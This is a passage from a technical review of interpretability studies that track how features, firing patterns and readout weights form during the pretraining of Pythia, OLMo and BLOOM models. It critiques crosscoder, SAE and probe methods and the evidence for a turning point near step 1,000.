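All these results assume that the decoder norm measures how strongly the network represents a feature. Ge and colleagues tested this on a smaller crosscoder with 6,144 latents. For every latent and every checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from the network's activations whether the latent was active. If the norm is a good measure, the probe should make fewer errors where the norm is high. The correlation between norm and probe error averaged −0.867 across latents, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

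This is good evidence that the norm tracks how easily a linear classifier can read a latent's firing pattern from a checkpoint, but the test has two limits. First, the crosscoder supplied the labels used to train the probes, and each input kept the same labels at every checkpoint. If a concept had applied to different inputs early in training, the probes for those checkpoints would have been trained on the wrong labels. Second, a probe can succeed when the network has not learned the concept. Even an untrained network gives each word a recognisable activation, so a probe for plural nouns could do fairly well by learning which words are plural.

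### What the network learns before step 1,000

The model's loss falls rapidly in the first 1,000 steps, although few features form in that time. Ge and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple word statistics. They compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens in a sample of 10 million tokens. Early in training, the predictions came close to these frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value possible for a model that predicts from these frequencies alone.

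They also estimated how much of the activation space the features occupy. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and d̂ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, its dimensionality is

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ·dⱼ)².

A latent perpendicular to all others has Dᵢ = 1. Two latents with identical directions have ½ each, so duplicates should not distort the total over all latents much. This total fell and then rose around the turning point, ending at about 70% of the layer's 768 dimensions in the largest crosscoder. The researchers interpret this as the network compressing its initial features to make room for new ones.

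To connect features with behaviour, the team estimated how much each latent contributed to tasks such as subject–verb agreement. They multiplied the latent's strength by the average gradient of the task score over ten steps between its normal strength and a comparison value. On phrases such as "The teachers near the desk", latents for plural nouns became important first. Three other latents then each became the largest contributor at different points in training. One responded to compound subjects and to descriptions placed after a noun, such as "near the desk", and the other two responded to the ends of such descriptions. For most tasks, removing a few dozen of the top latents disrupted performance, and keeping only those latents restored it. The exception was completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", for which the top latents were necessary but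 not sufficient.

### What a shared firing pattern cannot represent

All 32 checkpoints use the same number zᵢ(x) for a given input. The gate lets a latent fire on fewer inputs at checkpoints where its norm is small, but the latent also fires on all of those inputs at checkpoints where its norm is larger. Between any two checkpoints, the set of inputs it fires on can therefore grow or shrink, but it can't lose some inputs while gaining others.

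Suppose a network first represents words that end in "s", such as "teachers" and "was", and later represents plural nouns, such as "teachers" and "people". To follow this change, a single latent would have to fire on "was" only at the early checkpoint and on "people" only at the late one. The first requires the latent's norm to be larger at the early checkpoint and the second requires the opposite, so one latent can't do both. The crosscoder must either use a single latent that fits both patterns imperfectly or split the concept into two latents.

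Ge and colleagues argue that putting unrelated features into one latent would contradict their crosscoder's training objective, because the features would activate together and add noise to the reconstruction. Such a latent would also respond to several unrelated things, and they report seeing no sign of this in their interpretability evaluation.

The argument is right for unrelated features, but a small calculation shows that it is much weaker for a concept that shifts gradually. Take one early and one late checkpoint. At each, the concept contributes 1 to the activation on a share q of all tokens, and a share s of these tokens is the same at both. The best single latent has strength 1 on the common tokens and ½ on tokens that belong to only one of the patterns. The total squared error that remains is

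q(1 − s), compared with 2q if the crosscoder has no latent for the concept.

If the patterns have nothing in common (s = 0), the error is q, the same as if the latent represented only one of them. Combining them has no benefit, as Ge and colleagues say. But if the patterns share 80% of their tokens, one latent removes 90% of the error. Training then puts little pressure on the crosscoder to use a second latent, even though a fifth of the inputs have changed.

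The interpretability evaluation would probably not detect this either. Researchers describe a latent from the inputs that activate it most strongly, and the combined latent activates most strongly on inputs that both patterns share. In the example, its top samples would mostly be words like "teachers", while "was" and "people" would activate it more weakly. The reconstruction error is a better check, because at the early checkpoint the activations for "people" would contain less of the latent's direction than the crosscoder predicts, and those for "was" would contain more.

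### One concept in successive latents

The same calculation shows when the crosscoder should split a shifting concept between two latents. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a second latent for the concept reduces the error by q(1 − s). Using that latent instead for an unrepresented concept, which contributes 1 at both checkpoints on a share r of tokens, reduces the error by 2r. The crosscoder should therefore split the shifting concept if r is below q(1 − s)/2. With s = 0.8, it should split a concept active on 5% of tokens unless some unrepresented concept is active on more than 0.5% of tokens. For a concept active on 0.1% of tokens, the limit is 0.01%. Frequent concepts should therefore split more readily than rare ones. Larger dictionaries should also split more concepts, because the concepts they leave unrepresented are rarer.

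Ge and colleagues observed both effects. In the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, they found three latents (66688, 53542 and 42307) that responded to long stretches of repeated text and contributed to induction. Each appeared abruptly, lasted for one continuous period of training and disappeared abruptly, and the three periods did not overlap. They then looked for similar latents in crosscoders of different sizes, from 6,144 to 98,304 latents, counting a latent as similar if the cosine between decoder directions was above 0.7. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such latent was active at each checkpoint, whatever the size of the crosscoder, but in larger crosscoders more latents succeeded one another during training. This splitting mostly affected latents that fire often.

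Someone who counted the births and deaths of latents in the largest crosscoder would conclude that the network had gained and lost several features, even though it had represented repeated text throughout. The number of latents depends on the dictionary, so it can't be a property of the network. The researchers suggest that the network may still have refined the concept, since the latents fired in slightly different patterns. This is plausible, but the abrupt transitions between latents are poor evidence of sudden change. A gradual shift could also produce them if the crosscoder has to divide it into separate latents.

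Ge and colleagues call such cases rare. Their search may have missed some, because it required latents to have similar directions, and directions keep turning during training. A latent from step 3,000 and its successor from step 100,000 could have a cosine below 0.7 even if they represent the same concept. It would be safer to compare the two latents at the checkpoints where one replaces the other. The three latents that took turns in the subject–verb task would be good candidates, particularly the two that respond to the ends of descriptions.

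Splitting shortens measured lifetimes. If a concept lasts for 21 checkpoints but passes through three latents, those latents have an average lifetime of seven checkpoints, or 22%. Most lifetimes were above 60% even in the largest dictionary, where splitting is most common, so splitting can't have affected most emergent features this much. Combining two patterns in one latent lengthens measured lifetimes, because a concept that changes gradually looks as if it had stayed the same. Rare concepts are most vulnerable to this error, and the published lifetimes do not show how common it is.

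### Relative indirect effect

A decoder norm shows that a latent helps to reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, but the later layers may ignore it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured how much each latent affects subject–verb agreement. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each. To choose the checkpoints, they looked for large changes in accuracy or activations:

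| Model | Tokens seen at the three checkpoints | Increase in loss with reconstructed activations |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

The Pythia checkpoints correspond to about steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000, so the first two lie on either side of the turning point Ge and colleagues found. For Pythia and OLMo, the increase in loss is by far the largest at the final checkpoint, so that is where the crosscoder is most likely to miss something the network uses.

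As in the ablation test described at the beginning, the task score m is the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one, and a latent's indirect effect (IE) is how much m rises without it. Removing thousands of latents one at a time would be slow. The researchers instead approximate the effect as

IEᵢ ≈ −fᵢ × (average of ∂m/∂fᵢ at ten points between 0 and fᵢ).

For checkpoints A and B, the relative indirect effect is the later checkpoint's share of the total:

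RelIEᵢ = |IEᵢ^B| / (|IEᵢ^A| + |IEᵢ^B|).

With three checkpoints, each gets its own share. A latent with effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 has the shares 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The shares don't include the overall size of the effect, so the team selects the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint before comparing shares. The shares also don't include the sign, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and harms to the same degree at the next has a RelIE of 0.5, like one that helps equally at both. In OLMo, at least one latent was among the five most helpful at 4 billion tokens and among the five most harmful at 3 trillion. The team also sets averaged effects below 0.1 to zero. If the team does this before calculating the shares, effects of 0.09 and 0.11 give a RelIE of 1 instead of 0.55.

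As a check, the team removed the top ten latents for each task one at a time and measured the actual effects at two checkpoints. The ratio of these effects had an average rank correlation with RelIE of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. This mainly shows that the gradient approximation works, since RelIE estimates the same quantity. The relative decoder norm, which uses no information about the task, had average correlations of 0.787 and 0.843. Its lowest correlation was 0.316, on one task between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, where RelIE's was 0.934. So the norm is often a reasonable guide to which checkpoint relies on a latent, but it can fail early in training.

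### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues described the top latents by hand, without seeing their RelIE values. In Pythia, several latents that mattered at 1 billion tokens responded to specific words or parts of words, such as "woman", "-ans" or "-ists". By 4 billion tokens, latents for broader groups had become important, including one for plural nouns that refer to people. At the end of training, there were latents for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance". The researchers conclude that the model moves from detecting tokens to representing grammar.

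Accuracy on the task levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, but the important latents kept changing. Of the 24 latents in the full Pythia list, seven mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens and nine mainly at 286 billion. Only one mattered at both of these checkpoints but not at the first. The change was less extreme when the team looked at up to 100 latents for each task. In that analysis, the most important latents were mainly shared between the last two checkpoints.

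The trend towards grammar has exceptions. Of the nine latents specific to Pythia's final checkpoint, two detect line breaks and one has no clear meaning. Of the seven listed as specific to OLMo's final checkpoint, three detect line breaks and two have no clear meaning. A latent for nouns formed from other words, including verbs, mattered mostly at the end of training in Pythia, but the corresponding latent in OLMo mattered only at 4 billion tokens, the earliest of the three checkpoints.

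Some of the turnover may come from the crosscoder. These are the OLMo latents described as detecting plural nouns, with each checkpoint's share of their effect:

| Latent | What it detects | 4 billion | 33 billion | 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 675 | Regular plural nouns | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10692 | Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 13176 | Plural countable objects | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
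| 15717 | Plural nouns for people, by attribute or job | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 702 | Plural nouns after words such as "most" | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Latents 675 and 10692 have nearly the same description but matter at different checkpoints, like the successive latents for repeated text. They could also be an example of the decoupling that Minder and colleagues found, since these crosscoders use an L1 penalty too. If so, the network may have represented regular plural nouns similarly at both checkpoints.

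This would be easy to test. Without a gate, each latent in these crosscoders has one strength per input for all checkpoints, so two copies of the same concept would be active on the same tokens. The team has published its crosscoders, so anyone could calculate the correlation between latents 675 and 10692.

Decoupling is unlikely to explain all the changes. The team trained a separate crosscoder on only the 4-billion-token and 286-billion-token checkpoints of Pythia. This crosscoder also had a latent for prepositions that mattered only at the later checkpoint, and neither crosscoder's list has an earlier latent with a similar description. The model may therefore have started to rely on prepositions after its accuracy had stopped rising, perhaps to recognise phrases that separate a subject from its verb. The researchers trained every crosscoder with three random seeds, but they report only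 reconstruction, sparsity and dead latents across seeds, not whether the same concepts had the same histories.

### Do features merge across languages?

Bayazit and colleagues argue that BLOOM's language-specific features gradually merge into shared ones, based partly on descriptions of the latents. In a crosscoder for the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, a latent for the French word "et" ("and") mattered almost only at the earlier checkpoint, while a latent for "who" and "that" in five languages mattered only at the later one.

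The appearance of a multilingual latent does not show that older latents merged into it. The same crosscoder has an English-only latent for "that", which mattered at both checkpoints. In the crosscoder for the three later checkpoints, the multilingual latent for such words has shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32, while the English latent for "that" has shares of 0.35, 0.41 and 0.24. If the multilingual latent had absorbed the English one, its share should have risen as the English latent's share fell. Instead, both remained important, although the English one became somewhat less so.

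For the other evidence, the team took the ten latents with the largest effect on agreement in each language and counted how many also appeared in another language's top ten. For number agreement, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese had a moderate overlap at 6 billion tokens, slightly less at 55 billion and much more at 341 billion. The dip does not fit steady merging, but it may not mean much, because with only ten latents per language, small changes in rank can move a latent in or out of the list.

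The rise at the end is larger, but the shared latents are little evidence that grammar has merged. The English and French lists share nine latents that matter mainly at 341 billion tokens. Two detect punctuation and brackets. The researchers left the other seven undescribed because they could not find a clear meaning. These seven may represent abstract grammar that is hard to recognise from examples, or they may have nothing to do with grammar.

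Hindi shared fewer latents with the other languages, and the researchers note that most of the shared ones are for punctuation or brackets. All 16 described latents on the Hindi list responded only to Hindi, including its possessive markers and verb endings. The researchers suggest that Hindi's more complex agreement rules require separate features. Hindi also made up only about 2% of the training data, compared with 15% for French, so the model may have had too little Hindi text to connect it with the other languages.

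A crosscoder might not show a merger as a new latent. Suppose a network has separate directions for English and French relative pronouns at 6 billion tokens and a single direction for both at 341 billion. The crosscoder can represent this with its two existing latents. One fires on English pronouns and the other on French ones at both checkpoints, but their decoder directions become the same at the later checkpoint. A third, bilingual latent would not reduce the error or the L1 penalty, so training would favor using that latent for another concept. The two latents would keep their norms and their "English" and "French" descriptions, so counting shared latents would not reveal the merger.

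Conversely, when a network divides one feature into two, the crosscoder can use two latents from the start, with the same direction at the early checkpoint and different directions later. To find mergers and divisions, researchers therefore need to compare the directions of different latents at the same checkpoint. If the cosine between the English and French latents rose from 0.1 at 6 billion tokens to 0.9 at 341 billion, that would be much better evidence of merging than a larger overlap in the top ten. Bayazit and colleagues do not report these cosines, but researchers could calculate them from the directions in the published crosscoders.

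## Whether firing patterns, directions or output weights settle first: the studies of 2026

A crosscoder gives each latent much the same firing pattern at every checkpoint, so it can't show when firing patterns settle. Stecher and colleagues could measure this because they trained separate SAEs at each checkpoint and matched the latents afterwards. *Learning to Read Out*, by Matteo He and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, tracks the readout (the unembedding matrix, which scores the possible next tokens). The readout also changes during training and affects every measurement based on a model's output.

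### Firing patterns before directions

Stecher and colleagues used checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M from steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint they trained one top-k SAE on each of four layers, for a total of 28 SAEs per model. They call a latent persistent if its lineage covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent latents in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one.

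The firing patterns of these latents were nearly final by step 1,000, but their directions approached their final values gradually over the rest of training. The researchers propose that the first 1% of training selects what a latent responds to, and the other 99% adjusts its direction. This fits the sharp turn that Ge and colleagues found near step 1,000 and the later drift that Xu and colleagues saw with SAE-Track.

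But a rotation of the whole layer would also make firing patterns seem to settle first. One could test for this by fitting a single rotation from the step-1,000 activations to the final ones, applying it to the old directions and recomputing the cosines. If the cosines rose sharply, most of the late adjustment would be rotation of the whole layer. The paper does not include this test.

The matching rule also favours stable firing patterns, since a latent whose pattern changed abruptly while its direction stayed the same could never count as persistent. But the rule does not guarantee that early patterns will match the final ones. If the changes were independent, five links at the threshold correlation of 0.5 would leave a correlation of only about 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 between the first and last patterns. The early match is therefore a real finding about the persistent latents, but they make up only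 2% of the 2,408 latents active at the end of the smaller model's training.

Many of the 51 latents respond to character-level artifacts, such as the symbol that replaces undecodable text or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. If a latent responds to only one token, the token's positions in the text determine its firing pattern before training starts, and only its direction can change. Even untrained networks have such latents, and about a third of the persistent ones were already weakly active at step 0. The comparison would be more informative about concepts if it covered only latents that respond to varied words, such as one in layer 8 that responds to "Although", "Despite" and "However" at the start of a sentence.

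### How much of the persistence comes from the SAEs

Each SAE trained for 4,000 steps on 64 activations at a time, or 256,000 activations in total, though an appendix gives 128,000. An SAE for Pythia-160M has 49,152 latents, with 32 active per token, so the average latent was active only about 170 times during training. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs for the same model on about 30,000 times as many tokens.

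Such short training probably makes the latents less reproducible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the share of latents that reappear when the SAE's seed changes. With 64 active latents, this share rose along an S-shaped curve with training length, reaching about 64% at one billion tokens. Such a curve starts out flat, so SAEs trained on a few hundred thousand tokens may share far fewer latents. But Stecher and colleagues use only 32 active latents and ignore those that rarely fire, and both choices increase reproducibility.

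They do not report a same-checkpoint baseline, but they repeated the analysis with other seeds and with a larger SAE training budget. The number of persistent latents varied by at most 12% between seeds. Similar counts don't show that the latents match, since two runs could each find about 50 persistent latents and have none in common.

The missing baseline matters most for the paper's comparison of broad and narrow latents. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the quarter of latents with the broadest firing patterns at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, against 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. Survival requires five successful matches in a row. If each match succeeded 84.5% of the time for broad latents and 36% of the time for narrow ones, the survival rates would be 0.845⁵ ≈ 43% and 0.36⁵ ≈ 0.6% even if the network had not changed. Both match rates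 are plausible, because latents that fire often are easier to find again.

The survival figures are also hard to reconcile with the number of persistent latents. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active latents at step 1,000, so the broadest quarter contains about 800. At a 43% survival rate, about 340 of these would have an unbroken lineage from step 1,000 to the end and should count as persistent, yet the paper lists only 37 from that step. A table caption suggests that persistent latents also had to contain the firing patterns of many others, which might explain the difference, but the formal definition does not include this condition.

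The researchers present stricter thresholds as further evidence that the persistent latents form early. The share present by step 1,000 rose from 73% (37 of 51) to 86% (37 of 43) when they required five checkpoints instead of four, and to 100% (37 of 37) when they required all six. But the stricter thresholds only removed latents that appeared later, and the 100% was guaranteed because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

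They also report that the number of latents appearing per training step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps. Part of this fall comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. The interval from step 1,000 to step 10,000 is nine times as long as the first, so if SAE noise produced the same number of false births in each interval, the rate per step would fall ninefold. In Pythia-410M, births (counted by the tokens on which new latents fire) fell about fivefold, from 1,414,000 to 287,000, which makes the fall in the rate per step 44-fold. The fivefold drop may reflect a real slowdown, but SAEs are also less reproducible on an untrained network, which adds false births to the first interval.

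The team also trained a simple classifier to predict from a latent's firing at step 1,000 whether the latent would persist. Given one persistent latent and one other, it ranks the persistent one higher about 80% of the time. Persistent latents are rare, however, so most of the latents it ranks highest do not persist. Of its top 37 in Pythia-160M, four were persistent, a precision of 10.8% against 1.2% for random guessing. The classifier may also be predicting which latents an SAE will find again. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used one SAE to predict which of its latents would reappear in another SAE trained on the same network with a different seed, and ranked such pairs correctly 87% of the time.

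### What happens when researchers remove the persistent latents

Stecher and colleagues argue that the model depends more on the persistent latents than on others. They removed all the persistent latents at once, across all four layers, and measured how much the prediction loss rose. They compared this rise with the rise from removing each of two other groups of about the same size. "Roots", like the persistent latents, contain the firing patterns of at least ten other latents, but they did not persist. "Leaves" contain no other latent's firing pattern, and the researchers chose them to match the persistent latents in layer and firing rate. The table gives the rise in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

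| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for persistent latents and roots overlap widely, so the evidence that persistence matters is weak. Computing an interval for the difference between the two groups on the same pieces of text would have been a more sensitive test. The result for Pythia-410M is much clearer. However, removing the leaves in that model did more harm than removing the roots, although the leaves were expected to have almost no effect. This contradicts the idea that latents higher in the hierarchy are more important.

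A more serious problem is that the paper claims its result holds without the character-level latents, but a breakdown of the 51 persistent latents in Pythia-160M shows the opposite. Removing the 19 that the team could not interpret well, most of which respond to character fragments, raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the 32 with clear meanings raised it by 0.001 nats, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17. These figures provide no evidence that the model depends on early, persistent concepts that a person could name.

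The paper also describes the removal inconsistently, as setting the latents to zero in one passage and as replacing them with their average in another. Setting a latent that fires on many tokens to zero also removes a roughly constant part of the activation that later layers may depend on, so the two methods can give quite different results.

The paper's last main claim is that the persistent latents organise the others. By the end of training, 64% of active latents in Pythia-160M were persistent or had a chain of links to a persistent latent, up from 31% at step 1,000. A link is supposed to require that two latents fire together more than twice as often as chance would predict, but the printed formula does not measure this. Suppose a broad latent fires on 5% of tokens and an unrelated narrow one on 0.9%. The broad latent then fires on 5% of the narrow one's tokens, so the ratio to chance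 is 0.05/0.05 = 1. The formula also divides by the narrow latent's firing rate, which gives 1/0.009 ≈ 111, so the unrelated pair passes the threshold of 2. If the code uses this formula, the filter excludes almost nothing. Another threshold, set so that chance should produce at most ten links, still offers some protection.

### The collapse in layer 11

None of the persistent latents in Pythia-160M come from layer 11, the last of its 12 layers. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents in that layer fell from 612 to 39, while the model's overall loss kept improving. A matching procedure records this drop as the death of several hundred latents.

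The team also examined the activations without an SAE and found that the network had changed. From step 80,000 to the end of training, the average length of the activations grew from 62 to 108, their most extreme value fell from 108 to 15, and their effective number of dimensions fell from 84 to 13. Training the SAE on ten times as many activations left 38 active latents instead of 37. Both SAEs worked badly. The model predicted worse with the original SAE than when the researchers replaced the layer's activations with their average.

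So the network's geometry changed, but the lat

 deaths are weak evidence about what happened to its concepts. A top-k SAE with 32 active latents is poorly suited to activations that fill only about 13 dimensions, and a probe might still find many of the old concepts there. In the collapsed layer, 84% of the variance lay in the directions that the readout uses most. This makes sense for the last layer, since only a normalisation step separates it from the readout. Understanding that layer therefore requires knowing what the readout does during training.

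### A dictionary for the readout

The readout has one row of weights per token. If h is the last hidden state and w is a token's row, the token's score is h·w. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout and the third from both changing together. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1), where the first number is the strength of "plural noun". Early in training, the readout row for "are" is (0, 1) and the row for "is" is (0, 2), so the scores are 1 and 2 and the model predicts "is". Later, the row for "are" becomes (1, 1), which raises its score to 4, and the model predicts "are". The hidden state hasn't changed, although the new output could make it look as if the model had just learned about plurals.

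The Cambridge team tracked the readout during training by fitting a crosscoder to its weights, a method they call parameter-trajectory crosscoding. It uses the gate and penalty of Ge and colleagues, but its input is a token's row of readout weights at each of 32 checkpoints, rather than activations. Each latent stands for a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. The method needs no text and counts rare tokens as much as common ones, but it assumes that a latent's tokens stay largely the same throughout training.

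The team's dictionaries for three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B explained 81% to 92% of the variance. For Pythia-160M, the team also compared a smaller shared dictionary of 8,192 latents with separate SAEs of the same size. The shared dictionary explained 78% of the variance with about 204 active latents per row, while the separate SAEs explained 73% to 82% with 925 to 1,150. The SAE trained only on the final checkpoint explained 79% on that checkpoint with 1,088 active latents, but it fails on early checkpoints. Part of the shared dictionary's advantage may come from longer training, because it made three times as many passes over the data.

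To find when the readout changes most, the researchers combined six measures, including changes in decoder norms and directions. In all three Pythia models, the combined score stood out most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. They checked this by randomly shifting each measure in time, which destroys any coincidence between the measures. The result was unlikely to be chance in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B (p = 0.005, the lowest value the test could give) and somewhat less clear in Pythia-6.9B (p = 0.04). Of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different settings and seeds, 20 gave the same period. Several kinds of change coincide in this period, but it is not when the weights move most. Simple measures of the readout's movement that don't use a dictionary peaked slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512.

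The team confirmed the timing without the dictionary by training probes on the rows of Pythia-160M. The probes had to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from the lexical database WordNet. Their median accuracy rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end, and for 33 of the categories the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. When the researchers excluded from the test any variant of a word in the probe's training data, such as "Dog" if the probe had trained on "dog", final accuracy fell only to 84%.

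The trajectories of individual latents over training are much less reliable than the timing. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of latents were strong early and then faded. In another dictionary, fitted without the checkpoints before step 256, the share was 0.02%. Removing the early checkpoints only from the main dictionary's curves left the share at 25%, so the difference came from the fitting data. In Pythia-160M, the share of latents that persist throughout training ranged from under 1% to 83%, depending on the sparsity penalty and other settings. Dictionaries with the same settings and different seeds agreed to within about one percentage point, so a result can be stable across seeds and still depend mostly on how the dictionary was fitted.

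The readout's weights can also change without affecting the output. Before the hidden state reaches the readout, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Doubling one of these factors and halving the corresponding readout weights leaves every score unchanged. The researchers remove differences in the readout's overall scale, but not in the scale of individual coordinates, so some of the measured reorganisation could be offsetting changes of this kind.

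### What hidden states contain before the model uses it

The Cambridge team then compared what a probe could read from the last hidden state with what the model scored higher. For subject–verb agreement, the probe had to tell singular from plural subjects, and the model had to score the right verb above the wrong one. The team also applied other checkpoints' readouts to the same hidden states, a test they call a readout swap. The table shows accuracy, with chance at 50%.

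| Task and model | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Model, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet are", 1B | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| The same, 6.9B | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| "The judge by the street appears", 1B | 98% | 48% | 48% | 93% |
| The same, 6.9B | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| "Herself" or "himself", 6.9B | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |

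The probes for these agreement tasks were near chance at step 0, so training had added the information. The researchers tested each probe on nouns outside its training set, so the result does not depend on memorised nouns. In the last row, the probe and the model improved together, so not every ability appears in the hidden state first.

The hidden states probably also had to change before the difference between singular and plural lined up with the output weights for "are" and "is". If a slow readout had been the only obstacle, a readout from a later checkpoint should have produced the right verb, but none of the intermediate readouts did better than chance. The delay was also short, since the model's accuracy on the agreement tasks in the table's first four rows had already risen by the next checkpoint, step 1,000.

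Some other readout swaps give more direct evidence of a lag. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's step-256 readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats. But only 2.3% of the predictions were for English, while Pythia's training data are about 97% English. For English alone, the best replacement lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73 nats. The lag was therefore small for most of the text Pythia learned from.

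Replacing the step-1,000 readout with the final one raised Pythia-1B's subject-verb agreement accuracy on step-1,000 hidden states from 80.0% to 92.5%. When the team first rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. That rotation fits all of the roughly 50,000 rows together, so it can turn the direction separating "are" from "is" the wrong way. Whether or not this explains the drop, the size of a swap's effect depends on how the researcher aligns the two readouts.

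The strongest evidence that the readout's own speed matters comes from an experiment on small models with 31 million parameters. Three runs had the same initial weights and data and differed only in the readout's learning rate. The median readout latent peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. At step 128, the loss of the run with the highest rate was 1.20 nats below that of the normal run and 2.08 nats below that of the run with the lowest rate. When training ended after 10 billion tokens, the three losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

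A faster readout also closed the gap between probe and output sooner. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others. The probes predicted how common the next token was, not a grammatical property, and the team trained only one model per setting. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models but only about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

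Even so, the experiment shows why outputs are an unreliable way to date what a model learns early in training. Judging by outputs at step 128, one of the three models was far ahead, but most of the difference was temporary. Causal measures have the same problem. Bayazit and colleagues calculate a latent's effect from the scores of the right and wrong verbs, so the effect can grow because the readout has learned to use the latent's direction, even if the latent has not changed. The Cambridge team found that the lag was largest early in training, so the problem is smaller for Bayazit and colleagues' later checkpoints. But some gaps lasted until the end of training, when Pythia-6.9B chose the right verb in only 75% of sentences such as "The author that admires the senators likes", while the probe scored 100%.

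### Several turning points near step 1,000

Four studies place an important change in Pythia near step 1,000, but each measured something different. Ge and colleagues found that the directions of latents turn near that step. Bayazit and colleagues found that accuracy on agreement and the similarity of raw activations change sharply between about steps 64 and 2,000. Stecher and colleagues found that firing patterns are nearly final by step 1,000. *Learning to Read Out* reports that the readout reorganises between steps 512 and 1,600.

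The four results are weaker confirmation than they seem because they are not independent. Pythia's only checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000 is at step 1,000, so a sudden change anywhere in this period will seem to happen near step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues have no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so their result shows only that firing patterns settled sometime in the first 1,000 steps.

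The models also share their data, batch size and learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rises until about step 1,430 and then falls. Any of these could cause a change at the same step in every model. In the small models, halving the period of rising learning rates did not move the peak of the readout latents, which is some evidence against the schedule as the cause. The Pythia runs with other seeds would help to show how much the timing varies, but none of the four studies reports using them for this.

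Step numbers also do not carry over to other models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found an abrupt change around steps 230 to 250 in all five seeds of a small model. It relied on text the model generated, so the change could have come partly from the readout. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that the timing of a transition in Pythia and GPT-2 models depends on the number of tokens and updates, so changing the batch size changes the timing. All Pythia models use the same batch size, so we can't tell from them whether tokens or updates matter more.

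OLMo-2-7B differs from Pythia in architecture, data and training recipe. *Learning to Read Out* places the readout's reorganisation in OLMo-2-7B between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or about 40 to 120 billion tokens, but the result could be chance (p = 0.12). In Pythia, the reorganisation happens between about 1 and 3.4 billion tokens. The two periods look similar only as fractions of training, at 1% to 3% for OLMo-2-7B and about 1% for Pythia. There is no obvious reason for this fraction to matter, since the planned length of a run affects early training only through the learning-rate schedule. In the older OLMo-1B, Bayazit and colleagues found changes at 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens, so there may not be a single turning point to compare.

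The order of events seems to be more consistent between models than their timing. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found the same sequence in OLMo-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. After a short initial phase, the activations spread out over more directions and then concentrated on fewer. Measuring this spread doesn't require a dictionary, but it describes whole layers, so it can't show what happened to a particular concept.

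*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) supports the idea that internal structure can precede correct answers. After 17 billion tokens of training, OLMo-2-7B chose the right fact from a prompt in 24.9% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. At that point, a simple model of how the network stores the facts' positions already explained 29% of the variance in its activations. However, how this structure was spread across the layers kept changing throughout training, and the full arrangement appeared only in the released model.

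*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also found changes long after the first 1% of training. OLMo-2 models could copy a label repeated in the prompt at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B model. The 7B model learned to retrieve a label that had appeared only once by 630 billion tokens, and the 1B model never did. Pythia-1.4B stayed at chance on this retrieval task at all six checkpoints, so its results could not confirm that copying develops before retrieval.

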